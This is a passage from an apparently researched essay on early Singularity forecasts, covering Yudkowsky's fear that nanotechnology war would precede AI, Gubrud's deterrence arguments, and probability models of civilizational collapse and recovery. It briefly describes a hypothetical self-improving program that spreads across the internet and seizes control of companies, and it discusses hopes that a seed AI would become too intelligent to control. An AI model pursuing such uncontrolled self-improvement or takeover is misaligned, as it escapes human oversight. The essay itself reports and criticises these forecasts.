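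Goertzel believed this. He had a design he considered complete, so he counted only the time to finish building it. His forecast is not quite consistent, since the same chapter allows one to three years for the conversational program and then refers to "1-4 years from real AI". Peter Voss was still more optimistic in 2007, predicting human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five. According to AI Impacts, he thought other researchers had chosen needlessly difficult routes and shortcuts probably existed.

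Yudkowsky's dates moved for the same reason. In March 1999 his realistic estimate was 2020. He then wrote his new theory of general intelligence, and in about 2001 the Singularity Institute published a guess that his critics and defenders have often quoted since. It expected its final-stage AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The most likely date was now at least ten years earlier, and 2020 had become the latest date in the range.

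The Institute called its dates "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". *The Plan to Singularity* treated funding as affecting when a seed AI would arrive more than whether it would. Yudkowsky thought that a couple of dozen staff might be too few to finish by 2010, but that they could probably finish "given unlimited time". This reasoning makes sense only if the remaining work is mostly known.

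Dan Clemmensen, who had given Yudkowsky the idea of the self-optimizing compiler, expected a superintelligence to emerge from the internet, without a budget, before 1 May 2006, ten years after he wrote his essay on the subject. The Australian writer Damien Broderick describes this forecast in *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), taken from his book about the Singularity, which he calls the Spike. In Clemmensen's favourite scenario, a student at MIT is up at two in the morning connecting a decision-making program to a database of knowledge about software. He uses the combined system to improve itself, then to improve his operating system, and then his program for breaking into other computers. By six he is running on the whole web, and by the close of trading he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

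Robin Hanson called this "wishful thinking", because people had been connecting computers to the internet for years without any sign of such a takeoff. The scenario also assumes that the student's first program can already program well enough to improve any software it finds, and achieving that was most of the task for a seed AI's designers.

Clemmensen said that it was illogical for anyone to agree with him. He reasoned that technology advances exponentially or faster, so most of the change needed for a Singularity would come in the final year, and nobody could see it coming ten years ahead. Broderick found this argument persuasive, though he thought the date preposterous.

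The numbers don't support the argument very well. If ability doubles every 18 months, the last year supplies about 37 per cent of the total, and it supplies more than half only if the doubling time is shorter than a year. Ten years beforehand, the world would have about 1 per cent of what it needs, which is why such a forecast looks absurd at the time, but a steady exponential is still easy to extend. These dates were unreliable because nobody knew what level of technology was enough.

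Yudkowsky came to a similar view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which treated the arrival of general AI as the product of three factors. Computing power can be read from a graph, but the other two, including how fast researchers will learn about thinking and algorithms, are unknown. Ignorance of any one factor is enough to ruin the prediction.

### The slower views

Many people who studied the future professionally did not expect superhuman AI in the period. In June 1996, the US Air Force released a 3,300-page study of what the world might be like in 2025. More than 200 people took part directly, and the planners consulted another 2,000 over the internet. Broderick found no truly discontinuous technology in any of its six scenarios, which ranged from rule by multinational corporations to a dominant power on the Pacific Rim. In the most technological scenario, computers had brought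 electronic referendums and virtual-reality entertainment.

Surveys of experts gave dates, though none of the best-known ones asked about seed AI. In 2005, William Bainbridge reported the answers of 26 contributors to a series of reports on the future of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He had asked when the knowledge and computing power would exist to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. The contributors had a professional interest in ambitious technology, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain such a late date. But the sample was small, and probably few of them were specialists in AI.

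A year later, the organizers of AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, informally polled participants. AI Impacts reports that 41 per cent thought it would take more than fifty years for AI to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. This standard is demanding, because a machine could be a better programmer than any human and still lack some human ability.

Experts had disagreed as widely a generation before. When 67 specialists in AI and computer science gave their views in 1972, roughly a third thought human-level intelligence was 20 years away, about as many said 50 years, and the rest thought it would take even longer. People at a 2011 conference about the effects of general AI gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, 35 years earlier than Bainbridge's group. The groups were asked different questions, but they also attracted different kinds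 of people. Those who travelled to a conference on the effects of general AI, or joined a mailing list about the Singularity, probably already expected it fairly soon.

The surveys still provide some evidence about when people expected seed AI. A successful seed AI would reach human level as it improved itself, so anyone who expected no human-level AI before 2085 cannot have expected a seed AI to succeed much sooner. An early date for human-level AI implies much less, because people might build a human-level AI that cannot improve itself.

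Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made the most carefully argued case for a very late date in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post answering Kurzweil's book. His guess, if forced to make one, was that human-level AI would take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that the Singularity would arrive even by 2300.

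Aaronson accepted that the laws of physics allow superhuman AI. His main reason for doubt came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier problem that has to be solved first. He thought human-level AI had many such problems ahead of it, and that nobody could see far enough ahead to count them. He had also worked on AI as a student, including on Cornell's robot football team, and found "plenty of exciting progress" in a field that was still very far from its goal. He saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must either be failing or be about to succeed within one lifetime.

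Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build an AI for knowledge that AI was far off. He argued that a problem feels extremely hard until someone knows how to solve it, however close the solution is. He said heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible a hundred years before they were achieved, and still did five years before. Michael Vassar, another commenter, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

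Both replies are strong objections to "centuries or millennia", and Aaronson's first reason supports them. If nobody can see the distance to the top, it could be short. But the same point counts against Yudkowsky's earlier dates. In 2000, he planned a race around the year 2020. In this exchange, he wrote that Moore's Law was no use for predicting when AI would arrive and that people had "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other".

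### Whether catastrophe counted

A date for AI may also rest on an unstated assumption that civilization survives until then. Vinge stated this assumption in the afterword to a 1986 novel, where he told readers that they would live through the Singularity if there was no general war. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept his range of 2005 to 2030 and called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the fairly near future.

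Forecasts that assume no catastrophe can sound more confident than they are. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 80 per cent chance by 2030 if no catastrophe comes first, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 60 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is one in two, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent, even though the forecaster is just as optimistic about the technology.

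CRNS dates deliberately exclude catastrophe, so Yudkowsky can look like an optimist in a list of AI forecasts. He gave 2020 as the realistic date for a seed AI, but in the same post he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it", because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology to come first. Together, the two estimates mean he thought a seed AI would most probably never be built.

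Aaronson also took catastrophe seriously, which pushed his forecast in the opposite direction from Kurzweil's. Kurzweil saw steady progress with an occasional setback, but Aaronson saw a few fragile successes that human stupidity might undo, this time leaving no survivors. He gave some weight to the doomsday argument, which holds that a person picked at random from everyone who will ever live is unlikely to be among the very first. If so, people alive now should doubt that billions of years of human history lie ahead. Aaronson took this as a reason to work on nearer problems and leave the Singularity to others, while Yudkowsky's fear of an early catastrophe made him want to build a seed AI as fast as possible.

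## Why did they fear that catastrophe would come first?

Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology, which he feared could destroy humanity, to arrive about ten years before the AI he hoped could save it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he gave nanotechnology a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2012 if progress kept its present pace. He put the chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015 at 65 per cent, and between 2002 and 2020 at 95 per cent. He then moved the 50 per cent date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large new investments. On the same assumptions, he expected AI in 2020.

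He preferred a target of 2005 because he thought even an AI finished in 2010 would have only a 50% chance of arriving before a catastrophe.

In his March 1999 post, Yudkowsky gave "before 2015" as his most realistic estimate for nanowar. The earliest date he gave was 2003, three years before his most optimistic date for a seed AI. He therefore estimated that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival.

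### After the first assembler

Yudkowsky thought war would follow quickly because weapons would be easier to make than anything that could protect people from them. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, listed how long after the arrival of nanotechnology he expected various applications:

| Time after nanotechnology arrives | Application |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying machines built as weapons |
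| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Defences against self-copying machines that escape by accident |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| Never | Defences against the self-copying weapons |

Yudkowsky's plan gives one good reason to expect weapons before devices that improve the brain. A weapon only has to work in the open air, while a device that improves a brain has to work inside a living body, which is much harder. But this doesn't justify an estimate of three months or four years, and he showed no calculation for either.

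Yudkowsky's scenario began with Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to build an assembler, a programmable machine that puts molecules together piece by piece. If Zyvex succeeded, he expected the US government to confiscate the technology. The government might then conquer the world or keep the technology secret. If the secret got out, another country might launch a nuclear strike before it was too late. He thought this would end in either a dictatorship or a war fought with nanotechnology, though he admitted, "I'm not really sure how this would play out."

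He did nothing to hinder Zyvex. He believed he could not prevent nanotechnology and could only discourage the few developers who might listen to him, whom he considered "probably the best of all evils".

### Grey goo and nanowar

"Grey goo" is a phrase from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for self-copying machines that escape control and consume the living world. The phrase usually refers to an accident, whereas in a nanowar people would use such machines, or other products of nanotechnology, on purpose.

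At first, Yudkowsky did not separate accidents from crimes. In *Major Technologies*, posted on 5 January, Yudkowsky (1999) named grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most likely ways for humanity to die. He feared that naive researchers would publish their results and "someone will reduce the Earth to grey goo", which sounds more like a crime than an accident. He suggested that researchers work in threes, take the best available truth tests and, ideally, keep the equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

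Later that day, Yudkowsky accepted that "active shields", large systems of defensive nanomachines, might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but wrote that "military red goo will win every single time". By August, he was no longer worried about goo, only about "deliberately developed weapons".

Precautions are more useful against accidents than against weapons. An engineer who fears an accident can build machines that run only on a chemical not found in nature, but a weapons designer will leave that precaution out because the weapon is meant to feed on whatever it finds.

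Yudkowsky argued that no active shield could survive a fusion bomb, which an attacker's machines could build and deliver. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member of the Extropians list, replied that this was like demanding that an elevator's safety system work even if someone blew up the building. A nuclear weapon is no use to an attacker who doesn't know where to aim it. Sandberg wanted a proper comparison of each weapon with each countermeasure, to find out where one side had the advantage.

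Billy Brown, another member, questioned the physics. He thought nanotechnology might shrink a nuclear weapon to a kilogram but not to a milligram, because stopping neutrons depends on how many atomic nuclei are in the way, and rearranging atoms doesn't change that.

Sandberg's criticism was fair, since a weapon that defeats one kind of shield doesn't show which side would win a war. But Yudkowsky's fear didn't depend on the attacker winning. If both sides could do enormous damage and neither could stop it, a war might kill everyone.

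### Why deterrence might fail

The nuclear powers had avoided nuclear war for half a century, so Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that nanotechnology would be different. He relied mainly on Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, whose draft conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* he called the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen.

Gubrud wrote that the nuclear stalemate had held because each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so neither could hope for a meaningful victory. He argued that nanotechnology would undermine two kinds of stability. An arms race is stable if building weapons faster than a rival brings no great advantage, and a crisis is stable if attacking first brings none.

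The arms race would be unstable because the factories could copy themselves. Gubrud thought they might do so in as little as fifteen minutes. Suppose two countries have equally good factories, but one starts an hour before the other. It gains four doublings:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

The country with the head start would have sixteen times as many factories as its rival until it began to run short of materials or energy. Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one in weapons might be enough for a successful surprise attack. In contrast, the world's nuclear stockpile took about forty years to reach its peak in the mid-1980s, so starting an hour late put a country at no disadvantage.

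A crisis would be unstable because the two sides' weapons would be mixed together. During the Cold War, submarines could hide in the ocean with enough missiles to retaliate after any attack. Gubrud expected both sides to fill the sea with tiny sensors and weapons, so that nothing as large as a submarine could hide there. One side could then secretly order all its machines to fire at the same instant. The other side's machines might be programmed to fire back, but the attack would hit many of them before a warning could reach them, because no warning can travel faster than light. As the number of machines grew, enemy machines would be closer together and have less time to react. The danger would be greater in orbit, where some weapons could strike at or near the speed of light.

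Nuclear weapons might not deter such an attack. Gubrud described how assemblers could build machines to dig shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, interceptors in almost any number, and insect-sized devices to quietly disable an enemy's missiles. A nuclear power that saw a rival preparing this would have a reason to attack while its own missiles still worked. Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology would take less visible preparation to develop than nuclear weapons, and that countries would gain more by using it.

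Gubrud was less certain than Yudkowsky about how this would end. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a strong deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined, partly because radiation damages small machines. Countries might respond by building millions of warheads, which could create a new but perhaps unstable balance of terror. He hoped to prevent the confrontation through inspections, a treaty against weapons in space, and eventually a shared international security system.

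Gubrud also thought that advanced AI might cause the same instability without nanotechnology. A fully automated military industry could also copy itself, though more slowly, and it would have no people to get tired or refuse orders. His argument is therefore a better reason to fear nanowar than to hurry AI. Yudkowsky accepted the reason to fear nanowar and put his hopes in a single AI that nobody could use as a weapon.

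Yudkowsky's other main source was an article by Thomas McCarthy on nanotechnology and the world system. In March 2000, a commenter from the Institute for Global Futures Research complained that McCarthy said what nanotechnology "will" do without the overwhelming evidence needed to justify that word. The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky, who summed up his argument with "So the world will blow up. This is the logical consequence."

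That same month, Yudkowsky (2000) told someone working on military policy for nanotechnology that preventing nanowar was "hopeless" in the long run. He asked for a delay instead. Nanotechnology would also make extremely powerful computers possible, and he wanted at least a couple of years to run an AI on them before the war began.

A member who called himself Zero Powers asked why mutually assured destruction wouldn't work as it had for nuclear weapons. Robert Bradbury asked why anyone in their right mind would start such a war. He thought nanotechnology would remove the usual reasons for fighting, because people who disliked their government could build a new country in the ocean. He also thought the majority would unite against any madman.

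Gubrud partly answered this by arguing that countries that want peace might still attack first if they believed they were about to be disarmed. He also expected nanotechnology to create new quarrels, because countries that could make everything at home would lose the shared interests that trade creates, and the seabed and outer space would become worth fighting over. Bradbury still had a point, because Gubrud showed how a confrontation could get out of hand but not how likely one was, and Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 70 per cent depended on one being very likely.

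### A choice between two actions

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation", and his plan gives an example with two actions. One has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For the other, the chances are 20 per cent and 45 per cent. Comparing the actions means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

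Let S be how good the Singularity is and W how bad nanowar is, and count a future with neither as zero:

First action: 0.50S − 0.30W

Second action: 0.45S − 0.20W

The second action lowers the chance of a Singularity by 5 percentage points and the chance of nanowar by 10. If S is the value of the Singularity and W is the harm of nanowar, the second action is better only if 0.10W is greater than 0.05S, so nanowar must be more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. If S is 100 and W is 40, the first action has the higher expected value, 38 against 37. If W is 60, the second does, 33 against 32.

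Counting "neither" as zero makes sense only if that state can last, and Yudkowsky believed it could not. He expected life as people know it to end either when they "blow ourselves up or invent better minds". The first action leaves a 20 per cent chance of neither outcome, and the second leaves 35 per cent. Suppose that a fraction q of these undecided futures eventually reach the Singularity, and the rest end in nanowar. The total chance of a Singularity is then:

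First action: 0.50 + 0.20q

Second action: 0.45 + 0.35q

The second action is now better only if q is more than one third, however bad nanowar may be. Yudkowsky's estimate for humanity was at most 30 per cent. If q is 0.3, the second action looks safer but is worse by half a percentage point. Someone who expects most delays to end in war should therefore accept a higher risk of war now for a better chance of a quick Singularity.

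Yudkowsky wrote that he never did this arithmetic, because rough comparisons were enough when one choice was clearly better. He considered navigation the wrong tool when small changes in the assumptions would change the answer. They do change the answer in his own example, but he thought the real choice was much clearer.

### How the forecast became a deadline

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to war, so he thought AI had to arrive first, which ruled out the slower routes to superhuman intelligence. In January 2000, he argued that uploading required more advanced nanotechnology than weapons did and would therefore come too late, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was planning. He also thought that people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI projects, even if they were right that uploaded humans would be kinder than AIs, because a fight between the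 two camps would delay both technologies and make nanowar more likely.

The deadline also led him to accept almost any kind of Singularity. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote in the plan. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical piece on the EA Forum, quotes the March 1999 post at greater length. In the post, Yudkowsky says he was in a hurry only because each year of waiting gave people another chance to wipe themselves out. He was sure that they would create a Singularity eventually if they survived, and he would not otherwise care whether it came now or in ten thousand years.

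### Den Otter's objection

A member of the Extropians list who signed himself den Otter answered on 25 March 1999. He thought people who feared a war should leave Earth, perhaps for Mars, and work on uploading there. He told Yudkowsky, who he thought overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated superintelligence, that nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people". He compared superintelligence and nanotechnology to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He believed a superintelligence would have everyone else at its mercy, so he would accept a Singularity only if he became superintelligent himself. Until then, he thought, a rational person should do almost anything to delay it.

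Yudkowsky replied the same day. He dismissed the Mars colony as impractical. He didn't dispute that a superintelligence would be more powerful than any weapon, but he argued that it might be kind. He saw a significant chance of that, and no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". He also thought den Otter's policy was self-defeating. If everyone insisted on being the first to become superintelligent, they would all sabotage one another, and even a well-placed person would have at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning. The delay would also make a war more likely.

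In another message, Yudkowsky called it "a fifty-fifty coinflip" whether a superintelligence would treat humanity well. He still considered this chance ten times as large as that of all other happy outcomes combined. Billy Brown disagreed with that comparison. He thought people had a very good chance of surviving new technology without an early seed AI, because change would be gradual enough for them to cope. But he also wanted faster progress, because more people would die of old age the longer it took.

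The case for building AI quickly depended on when nanotechnology would arrive. Suppose that building an AI now gives a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome, and that twenty more years of research would raise this to 80 per cent. If there is a 90 per cent chance of nanowar in those twenty years, waiting leaves only an 8 per cent chance of a good outcome. If the chance of nanowar is 20 per cent, waiting leaves a 64 per cent chance. Waiting is better whenever the chance of war is below 37.5 per cent. Taking a 50 per cent risk with everybody's life was therefore reasonable only if Yudkowsky was right that war was both likely and close.

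The argument resumed that summer, when den Otter called the AI route "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He suggested uploading everyone involved in a project at the same time. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology would be possible in 2015 but uploading would not reach the average person until 2060, so den Otter would have to hold off nanowar for 45 years.

Den Otter noticed that this mixed two timetables. The dates for uploading assumed that nobody had nanotechnology, although Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to produce, within a year, almost everything Drexler had described. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and put uploading four years after nanotechnology. He also reread the article he had cited for his date of 2040 and found that it described mapping the brain's wiring, not uploading. The revised timetable made den Otter's plan more plausible, but uploading would still come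 too late, because Yudkowsky expected military goo after three months.

Den Otter also pointed out that a superintelligence could keep inventing new ways to defeat its enemies, while goo was stupid and people might trick or avoid it. Yudkowsky saw little difference between "vaporizing the planet and toasting it to charcoal". He thought the important difference was that an AI could have a conscience. He admitted that he might be as naive about the military uses of AI as he believed Zyvex was about those of nanotechnology, and that any technology that could save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a seed AI would go from too weak to be dangerous to too intelligent to control before anyone had time to use it as a weapon.

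Den Otter's warning about superintelligence now looks sounder than his plan to escape it, and Yudkowsky later came to see AI as the main danger. In 2002 Bostrom made a more careful case for the same order of events, with superintelligence arriving before nanotechnology, in a passage that *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that getting it first would help them deal with nanotechnology, while getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is a good argument unless extra years of preparation would let people make superintelligence safer, in which case it is much weaker.

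### What happened to nanotechnology

The deadline passed without any assemblers. Yudkowsky originally gave nanotechnology only a small chance of arriving after 2020, so his forecast failed even with the wide margin he had allowed. Drexler's 1995 prediction that it would arrive in 2015 was also wrong.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, counts this among Yudkowsky's clearest failures. As he understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. He acknowledges that he deliberately chose examples of bad predictions, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time.

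Garfinkel quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010", because machines could already produce any DNA sequence, cells could turn DNA into proteins, and other instruments could place single atoms. Yudkowsky concluded that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein to build a device that "would give us nanotechnology overnight". Even if this was true, it didn't mean that anyone was close to working out what those 100 kilobytes should contain.

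He had also taken the growing investment in nanotechnology as a sign that it would arrive sooner. But Keiper explained in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) that "nanotechnology" had two meanings. Most of the money went to mainstream nanotechnology, such as very small particles and new materials, and much less went to Drexler's self-copying factories.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Cells already build proteins without them, and his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right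 positions.

*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between the two men in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry, but said they need water, which severely limits what they can make. Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanical devices and no water. Neither had an experiment that could settle it. Smalley had given good reasons why one kind of assembler would fail, and Drexler had calculations for another kind that nobody knew how to build. Chris Phoenix, a supporter of Drexler's approach, wrote in *Time and Nanotech* that many scientists were unsure whether it would work, and called this "an appropriate scientific position".

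In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler addressed grey goo in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They explained that a nanofactory could be a fixed machine whose parts cannot move around, live off natural materials or evolve. Such factories could still make more factories, so manufacturers would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, which Phoenix and Drexler wanted to ban. They considered weapons a more serious problem, because weapons would be easier to make than grey goo and would attract more money. Their design therefore removes most of the risk of an accident but not the danger of weapons, which Yudkowsky feared most.

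As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Researchers can move single atoms with a microscope's probe, make and break chosen chemical bonds, fold strands of DNA into precise shapes, and use AI to design new proteins. Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, makes tools for patterning silicon surfaces with atomic precision. None of this equipment can build a copy of itself, so nobody has been able to test Gubrud's argument about how self-copying machines would affect deterrence.

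## Could a seed AI arrive only after a catastrophe?

A passage in Yudkowsky's plan, "After WWIII", describes how humanity might get a second chance after losing the race against nanotechnology. In this scenario, nanotechnology, or just the prospect of it, sets off a general nuclear war. Most people die, but the species probably survives, perhaps in Australia. The war sets civilization back ten to fifty years, after which people face much the same race between AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky considered this one of the major possibilities.

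The second chance depends on the war starting early, because he thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors but a nanowar might not. He defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, but also counted a war that killed billions as at least a partial failure, even if a seed AI followed it.

Yudkowsky did not explain where "ten or fifty years" came from. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had published similar figures in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Kahn estimated that the American economy would need ten years to recover from a war that killed 20 million of the country's roughly 180 million people, fifty years if it killed 80 million, and a century if it killed 160 million. If most people died, as Yudkowsky imagined, Kahn's figures suggest a delay of more than fifty years.

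### Preparing for the next attempt

Yudkowsky could see only one way to influence a second race, which was to preserve knowledge of AI and computer hardware. He suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative" to store research insights and detailed techniques somewhere likely to survive a nuclear war. He also suggested a fuller time capsule, in case civilization took a thousand years to return.

This would have been cheap, but in 2000 there was little to put in the capsule. Nobody had built a seed AI, and Yudkowsky later declared all his designs up to 2002 obsolete. In 2020 the software company GitHub created a better-stocked capsule by storing a copy of its active public code in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, on film designed to last a thousand years. Anyone who found it would still have to build computers to run the code.

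Yudkowsky wanted "survival stations", most likely in space, so that people could survive a nanowar. The stations would have to support life indefinitely, let their inhabitants grow into a society of reasonable size, stay out of the line of fire, and be ready before military nanotechnology. He proposed designing them in advance so that people could launch them soon after nanotechnology arrived. But by the timetable he had posted in 1999, nanotechnology would produce weapons after three months and spaceships only after six, so the stations would be three months late unless somebody launched them on ordinary rockets.

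Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, also argued for self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He blamed the lack of progress on the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram. At that price, launching 10,000 tonnes would cost $50 billion to $100 billion, not including the station itself. He wanted the cost to fall at least tenfold, though he admitted that cheap access to space is very close to a weapon of mass destruction. As of December 2026, nobody has built a space settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth.

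Yudkowsky thought the most effective preparation was a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it in advance but not run it until nanotechnology had produced much faster computers, and it would make up for a lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. The real figure was about 200 million, but he was still right that Deep Blue's enormous speed made up for its much cruder way of choosing moves.

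Chess also shows the limits of brute force. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possibility needs 35 times as much computing power for each extra move it looks ahead. A computer a million times faster could search only about four moves further, or eight with the best methods for skipping hopeless lines. Somebody redesigning a mind has far more than 35 options at each step. Yudkowsky left open whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but thought human evolution made it worth trying. The plan would also mean running the AI for the first time during an emergency.

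If that failed, he suggested attaching tiny devices to neurons to make someone clever enough to write the AI. He recognized that this would require medical nanotechnology, which he expected to arrive after the weapons.

### The two attractors

Yudkowsky was confident that unless a war killed everyone, it could only delay a seed AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay in which he called superintelligence and extinction the two "attractors" of civilization, the states it eventually reaches and stays in. Civilization might go through many cycles of nanowar and regrowth, over a thousand years or a billion, but he thought it would end in one of the two as long as it kept changing. His best guess was that the first race would decide which.

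To put numbers on this, suppose each cycle ends in AI with probability a, in extinction with probability x, and otherwise in a collapse from which people recover. The chance of recovery is r = 1 − a − x. AI can arrive in the first cycle, or after one recovery, or after two, and so on:

a + ra + r²a + … = a/(1 − r) = a/(a + x)

If a is 0.3 and x is 0.1, r is 0.6. AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in the first cycle, 48 per cent within two cycles and 59 per cent within three. The chance that it eventually arrives is 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent.

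In this example, AI is therefore more likely to arrive after a catastrophe than before one. The first cycle contributes 30 of the 75 percentage points, and the later cycles contribute the other 45. The same is true whenever a and x add up to less than one half, because recovery is then the most likely end to a cycle.

The length of each recovery greatly affects when AI arrives, but not the chance that it eventually does. In the example, civilization goes through an average of 1.5 recoveries before it reaches AI or extinction. The average delay is therefore 75 years if each recovery takes 50 years, and 1,500 years if each takes 1,000.

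The formula also counts every AI as a success. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that he used to think the Singularity would happen as long as humanity survived, and would be too intelligent to go wrong. But in 1999 he had also given even odds that a superintelligence would treat people well. With those odds, the 75 per cent chance of AI becomes a 37.5 per cent chance of a good outcome, and extra cycles don't improve it unless people use the time to make AI safer.

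### Would the odds stay the same?

There is no strong reason to expect a and x to stay constant. Survivors who kept their knowledge of AI would have a head start, but they might also have kept their knowledge of weapons. They might have learned to avoid war, or outlawed the research that led to it.

If only one of the two probabilities changes, the eventual chance of AI moves up or down. If both shrink, the conclusion itself can fail. Suppose a and x are 0.3 and 0.1 in the first cycle, 0.15 and 0.05 in the second, and keep halving. The chance that civilization never reaches either state is then:

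0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × … ≈ 0.39

The chance of AI is 46 per cent and the chance of extinction is 15 per cent. There is a 39 per cent chance that neither ever happens, even with unlimited time. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires both continual change and a chance of reaching one of his two states that does not shrink too quickly from one cycle to the next.

History would be a poor guide to these probabilities, even after several cycles of collapse and recovery. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom pointed out that nobody survives to record a disaster that kills everyone. People who looked back on three collapses would see that humanity had recovered each time, whether extinction had been very unlikely or they had been lucky.

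### Would civilization recover?

Vinge's talk also describes a scenario called "The Wheel of Time", in which disaster and recovery follow each other indefinitely. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, reported that he considered this the most probable of the futures he described. None of those futures included a Singularity, though he still thought a Singularity was the most likely outcome if catastrophe did not come first.

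He could say little about how far civilization would fall each time, or for how long, and wrote that "we know almost nothing about such cycles". He asked whether full recovery was possible and which disasters would be hardest to recover from. Most of the speculation he knew of concerned only the first recovery. He mentioned both Kahn and a 1954 book by the geochemist Harrison Brown, as well as one of his own novels, in which archaeologists and people who salvage old software are the most important characters.

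Brown gave the classic reason for pessimism in *The Challenge of Man's Future*. Early industrial societies started with rich ores and fuel near the surface, and they used up the best deposits first. Today's industry can work with poorer deposits because it already has powerful machines. People who lost those machines might never be able to rebuild them. Bostrom also took this possibility seriously, but noted that good records of past technology would make recovery easier.

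Metals are probably the smaller problem. A war would leave enormous quantities of steel, copper and aluminium in ruined cities, often purer than any ore. Fuel is harder to replace because people have burned it. A lot of coal remains, and survivors could use wood, water and wind, but nobody has gone through an industrial revolution without large supplies of cheap fossil fuel.

A small population can also lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the island's older sites but not in its later ones. In Henrich's model, most learners fall short of the expert they copy and only a few surpass the expert, so a small group has too few of these exceptional learners to maintain its most difficult crafts. Other researchers dispute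 his account of Tasmania. If he is right, a small group of survivors could lose skills in the same way. Books would help, but making advanced computer chips requires thousands of specialists, and much of what they know is not in books.

Suppose a war in 2000 had killed 90 per cent of the world's six billion people. Growing at 1 per cent a year, the 600 million survivors would need about 140 years to reach 2.5 billion, the population of 1950, when the first electronic computers were in use. That is much longer than Yudkowsky's fifty years, though survivors who already knew how computers worked might not need so many people.

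Some evidence also supports optimism. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Vinge noted that it barely shows in the long record of technology and population. But the plague left buildings, tools and farmland intact, which a nuclear war would not. Past recoveries also followed smaller or more local losses than Yudkowsky had in mind, so they are good evidence that people would recover to some degree, but much weaker evidence that they would soon be close to building AI again.

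### Other places to stop

Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential risks, which he defined as threats to destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, into four classes:

- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. His examples include the misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence.
- In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into something greater.
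- In a "shriek", they do, but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", an advanced civilization gradually loses everything people value.

Yudkowsky's two attractors do not account for crunches. Bostrom thought a crunch might happen because people had exhausted their resources, a world government had stopped technological progress, or some necessary technology had proved too difficult to develop. Any of these could leave people alive for a very long time without a superintelligence.

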